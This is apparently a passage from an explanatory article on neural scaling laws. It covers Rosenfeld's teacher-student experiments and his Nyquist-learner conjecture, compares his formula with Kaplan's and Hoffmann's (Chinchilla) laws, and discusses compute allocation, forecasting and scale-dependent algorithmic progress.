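Label noise adds to all of these. To separate the sources, Rosenfeld built a case with neither realizability error nor noise. He split CIFAR-10 in two, trained a small network (the teacher) on one half, and had it label the other half. He then trained other networks (the students) on various amounts of the relabeled data. The largest student was eight times as wide as the teacher. Any student at least as wide as the teacher could in principle copy it exactly, and the teacher's labels contain no noise.

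If uncertainty and learning deficiency were absent too, error should drop suddenly to zero once there were enough examples, just as two points determine a straight line. Uncertainty alone should make error fall towards zero as a power law, while learning deficiency should make it level off above zero. Rosenfeld found a power law followed by a plateau, and the 2019 formula fitted the results well. Error stopped improving even before the students reached the teacher's size. He concluded that uncertainty produces the power law and learning deficiency the plateau, and called it "quite embarrassing (and encouraging)" that deep learning might be so far from the lowest possible error.

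The experiment shows that a power law can appear without noise and without a mismatch between network and task. The explanation of the plateau is much weaker. It rests on one dataset and one teacher, and the experiment reused the fixed hyperparameters from 2019. A longer run or a better learning rate might have lowered the plateau. Those settings also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so an exact copy of the teacher would not necessarily minimize the training objective. Rosenfeld also defined learning deficiency as a failure to fit the *training* examples, but he inferred it from errors on test data.

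*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) also describes students that fail to match their teachers despite having the capacity to do so, and examines poor optimization as a cause. Rosenfeld's plateau is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. Liu and colleagues used artificial teachers and shallower students, and found that the exponent for depth was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 with longer training. Stopping at a different point can thus change the scaling law itself, so a fixed training schedule is a real concern.

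### Other explanations of the power law

Rosenfeld's three sources don't predict how steep the power law should be. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the steepness depends on how many dimensions the data has. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they occupy a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. If a network is fitting a function over a manifold with $D$ dimensions, its loss should fall roughly as $m^{-4/D}$. With 20 dimensions, halving the loss would take 32 times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation with artificial teacher networks whose dimension they could vary, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models.

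Rosenfeld saw this as support for his view and credited Bahri and colleagues with a more rigorous version, which distinguishes four regimes by the relative amounts of data and network width. He also pointed out that the theory assumes that networks fit their training data perfectly, so it does not explain the plateau.

Theorists disagree about how far the power law comes from the data. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the mainstream view is that it comes from power laws in the data. A few words or facts are very common and most are rare, and a network that learns the common ones first will improve as a power law. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel start from data of this kind in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether such data are the origin, and *Neural Scaling Universality* supports a rival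 view, in which general features of the network and the task fix the exponents and the details of the data hardly matter. Rosenfeld's position was closer to this rival view. He wrote that the power law didn't seem to come from properties such as a long tail of rare cases.

The best evidence so far on how error falls with *data* favors the first camp. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the measured exponents on two very different collections of text.

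### Nyquist learners

In the last chapter of the thesis, Rosenfeld asks whether a different kind of training could escape the power law in data. He took the idea from signal processing. A signal is band-limited if it contains no frequencies above some maximum, and by the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, sampling at twice that maximum is enough to reconstruct it perfectly. A sound with no frequencies above 20,000 cycles per second needs 40,000 samples per second, and further samples add no information.

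He conjectured that the same holds for learning. If the correct outputs are a band-limited function over a manifold of finite extent, some finite number of examples should determine that function everywhere. Uncertainty error would then disappear. Further examples would help only by averaging out noise, and any other improvement would require a larger network. He also hypothesized that natural tasks are of this kind, because neighboring inputs rarely have wildly different answers. He thought present training methods follow power laws because they don't exploit this. He used the term "Nyquist learner" for any algorithm that limits the frequencies in the function the network learns.

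A function on a circle made of a constant and $k$ frequencies has $2k+1$ coefficients, so $2k+1$ noiseless samples at different points determine it. But this requires knowing the circle and the frequencies in advance, and nobody knows the manifold of photographs. The number of examples needed could also be finite but too large to collect. A task that needed ten samples along each of 20 dimensions would require $10^{20}$ examples. Classification poses a further problem because a label that jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a boundary is not band-limited, though the probability of each label might be.

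Others had linked band-limited functions to learning before the thesis. *A New Perspective on Machine Learning* (2019) argues that they make perfect learning possible, but its theorem guarantees this only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) derives how fast the error of ordinary networks falls on band-limited data. In one dimension the squared error falls as $1/n^3$, which is fast but still a power law. This agrees with Rosenfeld's claim that ordinary networks don't take advantage of the band limit, but it doesn't show that another algorithm could.

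Rosenfeld stated the conjecture informally and without proof. He left open the question of how to design a Nyquist learner, but considered it "within grasp". Nobody appears to have built one or tested the conjecture under that name since, though related work may exist under other names.

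## Comparison with later scaling laws and use in forecasting

Rosenfeld's preprint came out in September 2019. Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave a joint scaling law for the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, roughly 37 times as many as the largest language run in the 2019 study, and their largest training set held about 16 billion words, roughly 160 times as much text as that run used.

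### Kaplan's formula

With $m$ for model size and $n$ for the number of training tokens, the formula is

$$L(m,n) = \left[\left(\frac{m_c}{m}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} + \frac{n_c}{n}\right]^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\beta = 0.076$ is the exponent for model size, $\alpha = 0.103$ is the exponent for data, and $m_c$ and $n_c$ are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues gave three reasons for this form:

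- Changing the vocabulary should multiply the loss by a constant, and adjusting $m_c$ and $n_c$ allows for that.
- With unlimited data, the loss should follow a plain power law in model size, $(m_c/m)^{\beta}$. With an unlimited model, it should follow one in data, $(n_c/n)^{\alpha}$.
- With a very large dataset, the extra loss from having limited data should shrink as $1/n$, because overfitting comes from random variation in the sample. This is why $n_c/n$ has no exponent of its own inside the brackets.

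They thought the last reason was much weaker than the others and relied mainly on the good fit. They also mentioned a more symmetrical version, in which each term keeps its own exponent and the sum has a separate one, but it needs one more constant and lacks the $1/n$ behavior. In 2026, Videau and colleagues found that a formula close to this version was more accurate than a plain sum.

As with Rosenfeld's envelope, the outer exponent makes extra data help larger networks more. With the fitted constants, increasing the training data from 2.2 billion to 22 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 for a network with a billion parameters and by 0.09 for one with 100 million.

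Kaplan's exponents look far smaller than Rosenfeld's, which were 0.56 for model size and 0.74 for data on WikiText-103. Much of the difference probably comes from the irreducible error, which Kaplan's formula leaves out. Suppose a loss falls from 3.0 to 2.8, and 2.5 of it is irreducible. The total has fallen by 7%, but the reducible part has fallen by 40%, so fitting the same runs with an irreducible term gives a much larger exponent. The ratio of the two exponents is more comparable, and it is nearly the same in both studies. It determines how fast the data must grow to keep up with model size $m$, which is as $m^{0.74}$ in Kaplan's fit and $m^{0.76}$ in Rosenfeld's fit to WikiText-103.

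| | Hestness and colleagues | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | dataset size, with the best model size found by search | model and dataset size jointly | model and dataset size jointly; also training steps and compute |
| Domains | translation, language, images, speech | images, language | language |
| Largest text run | about 400 million words | 41 million parameters, 100 million words | 1.5 billion parameters, 16 billion words |
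| Irreducible error | expected, but seen only on toy problems | a constant in the formula | expected, but not in the formula |
| Random-guess region | described, but not in the power law | covered by the envelope | not covered |
| Compute | no law | an allocation rule, untested | measured laws for loss and allocation |

Kaplan's team found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. A parameter count therefore describes a transformer much more completely than it did Rosenfeld's image networks, and the exact scaling policy matters less. The team also used a rule of thumb to set the learning rate from the model size, a simple case of the hyperparameter policy that Rosenfeld had left to future work.

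However, Kaplan's paper has no test of prediction as strict as Rosenfeld's forecasts of large runs. Its closest equivalent is a remark that the model-size trend extrapolates well to the very small and very large models left out of the fit.

### The compute law

Kaplan's main addition was a law for training compute. When the model size is the best one for the compute available, loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

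The compute law can't hold forever, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also found that it would eventually contradict their data law. The best allocation of compute adds data so slowly that, at some budget, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They put that point at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten (one petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day), and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind's language model Gopher, described in 2021, took about 6,700 petaflop-days to train.

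### Questions of credit

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI mention the 2019 paper twice. In their review of related work, they write that it "fits an ansatz similar to ours" (an ansatz is an assumed form for an equation). In a footnote, they add that it appeared after they had completed their own work. In his thesis, Rosenfeld describes their paper as following his. He writes that it presents very similar results for language modeling, one of the areas he had studied, and corroborates them at a much larger scale.

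Both accounts can be true, since Kaplan's footnote is about when his team finished and Rosenfeld's remark fits the order of publication. "Corroborate" is a fair word for the general finding that loss depends predictably on model and data size, but it is too strong for Rosenfeld's specific formula, because Kaplan's has no irreducible error and no envelope.

In *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) of the research group Epoch AI traces the modern study of scaling laws to Hestness and colleagues and credits Rosenfeld's team with the joint formula. He gives only the formula's core, the sum of two power laws and a constant. To model the transition away from random guessing, he prefers Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' formula or a more flexible one with many more constants.

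The best-known version of that core comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

$$L(m,n) = c + b\,m^{-\beta} + a\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is the core of Rosenfeld's formula, plus a coefficient on the data term that his envelope had made unnecessary. They had little need for an envelope, because even their smallest models were far better than random guessing. They justify the formula with a standard decomposition of error, in which $c$ is the loss of a perfect predictor of text, the model term is the added loss from using a finite network, and the data term is the added loss from training for a finite number of steps on a sample. Their reference list does not include the 2019 paper, and the formula is so simple that they may well have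 reached it independently.

### How to divide a training budget

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how large a model to train with a given budget. Rosenfeld's untested rule also gives an answer. It makes the best model size grow as $n^{\alpha/\beta}$, and if compute is proportional to $m \cdot n$, the best model size grows as

$$m \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The table applies this to the constants fitted in 2019 and compares the results with the later papers.

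| Source of the estimate | Exponent of compute for model size | Model growth for 10 times the compute | Data growth for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld's fit to WikiText-103 (100 million words) | 0.57 | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Rosenfeld's fit to the news dataset (0.9 million words) | 0.70 | 5.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Rosenfeld's fit to WikiText-2 (2 million words) | 0.82 | 6.6 times | 1.5 times |
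| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, three methods | 0.46 to 0.50 | 2.9 to 3.2 times | 3.2 to 3.5 times |

The WikiText-103 fit is much closer to Hoffmann's answer than to Kaplan's, but the exponents for the two smaller datasets are close to Kaplan's or higher, which is evidence against Rosenfeld having found the right allocation two years early. The runs on the smaller datasets also used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design for text, while the WikiText-103 runs used a transformer. The gap between the fits could therefore come from the network design, the amount of text or fitting error. Rosenfeld's networks were also trained on the same data many times, whereas Hoffmann's were mostly trained on each piece of text once.

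Even modest differences in these exponents matter when compute grows a thousandfold. Kaplan's allocation then reduces the number of training tokens per parameter to about 4% of its starting value. The WikiText-103 fit reduces the number of words per parameter to 38%, and an exponent of 0.50 leaves the ratio unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant in Hoffmann's case because the exponents for model size and data are almost equal.

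Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, though it is only one comparison at that scale. It doesn't show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, and the fitted estimates for that compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion.

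### Why the estimates disagree

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the disagreement on the learning rate, which a training run normally lowers gradually to a very small value. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models. Loss measured partway through such a run is worse than a properly finished short run would reach, because the learning rate is still high. This makes training on less data look less useful than it is, which favors spending extra compute on larger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

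*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes later work that adds two more causes of the inaccuracy in Kaplan's allocation exponents. Kaplan's team left word embeddings out of the parameter count, which matters most for small models, and used the same warmup (the initial period of rising learning rates) for every model size. In his text experiments, Rosenfeld also excluded embeddings, held the hyperparameters fixed and used small networks, so there is little reason to expect his allocation exponents to be more accurate than Kaplan's.

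The fitting method also matters. Hoffmann's third method, which fits the additive formula, gives an exponent with a reported range of 0.454 to 0.455. That range excludes the other two methods' estimates of 0.49 and 0.50, so it can't reflect the real uncertainty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published constants did not describe it well. Their own fit was substantially different.

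The practical conclusion has held up better than those constants. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as reproduced and robust, with exponents of about 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data, and a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often deliberately train smaller models on more tokens per parameter than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

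### What a joint law can forecast

A joint scaling law predicts the loss of a particular method on a particular kind of data from the network's size and the amount of training data. Even these predictions become less reliable the further they extrapolate from the runs used to fit the law. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the additive formula fitted well when they used all of Hoffmann's reconstructed runs at fixed budgets. When they fitted it only to the runs with less compute and predicted those with more, up to 50 times the compute of the largest fitted run, its accuracy fell, and it fell further as the gap in compute widened.

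The additive formula also has no term for the batch size. Each training step estimates the adjustment from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. Li and Maddison's alternative simulates training on a simple curved surface and includes this noise. In their experiments, it predicted the results of runs with up to 1,000 times the compute of those used for fitting, and did so better than the additive formula. Their largest model had only 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works at today's scale.

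Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". According to Villalobos, loss in training predicts performance on a new task reasonably well when that task resembles the training task, but not when the tasks are very different.

A scaling law also doesn't show when models will reach a certain loss. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know how fast budgets and data will grow and methods will improve. For example, a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, so a forecast based on compute and Gopher's method would have missed the improvement.

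### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study Rosenfeld advised, is about this missing part. It starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

To find out where the efficiency gains came from, the team first did ablation experiments on a small modern transformer. They replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from making all the changes together was only 7.9.

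They then compared the designs at several sizes. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Its advantage grows with compute because its loss falls faster. Removing the later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as compute grows. The results partly contradict the claim by Hestness and colleagues that a better design lowers the loss without changing the exponent. Most of the improvements tested fit that claim, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers does not.

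Extrapolated to typical budgets in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 times |
| Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 remains between that total and the 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small improvements might explain it.

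The figure of 352 is the least certain in the table. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in either exponent becomes a large one over such a long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The qualitative result is more robust, since the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains when the difference between the exponents is made 25% larger or smaller.

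If this is right, forecasters can't treat better methods and greater compute as independent trends and multiply them. Part of the apparent progress in methods occurs only because compute grows, so a limit on chips or energy would slow both. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

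Scale-dependent improvements are also easy to miss, because a method with a better exponent may look no better, or even worse, in a small test. In 2019, Rosenfeld suggested addressing this problem by fitting a curve to each candidate design and comparing the predictions at full size. But this approach requires accurate exponents, which small runs often don't provide.

### Progress since 2019

Training methods also seem to have improved rapidly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This estimate may understate the gains at the largest budgets because it concerns a fixed and fairly high loss.

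Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without any growth in compute or staff. For that to happen in their model, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain since coding agents arrived is 9%, though it has been rising. A scaling law fitted to one method can't include this effect, because the method itself changes.
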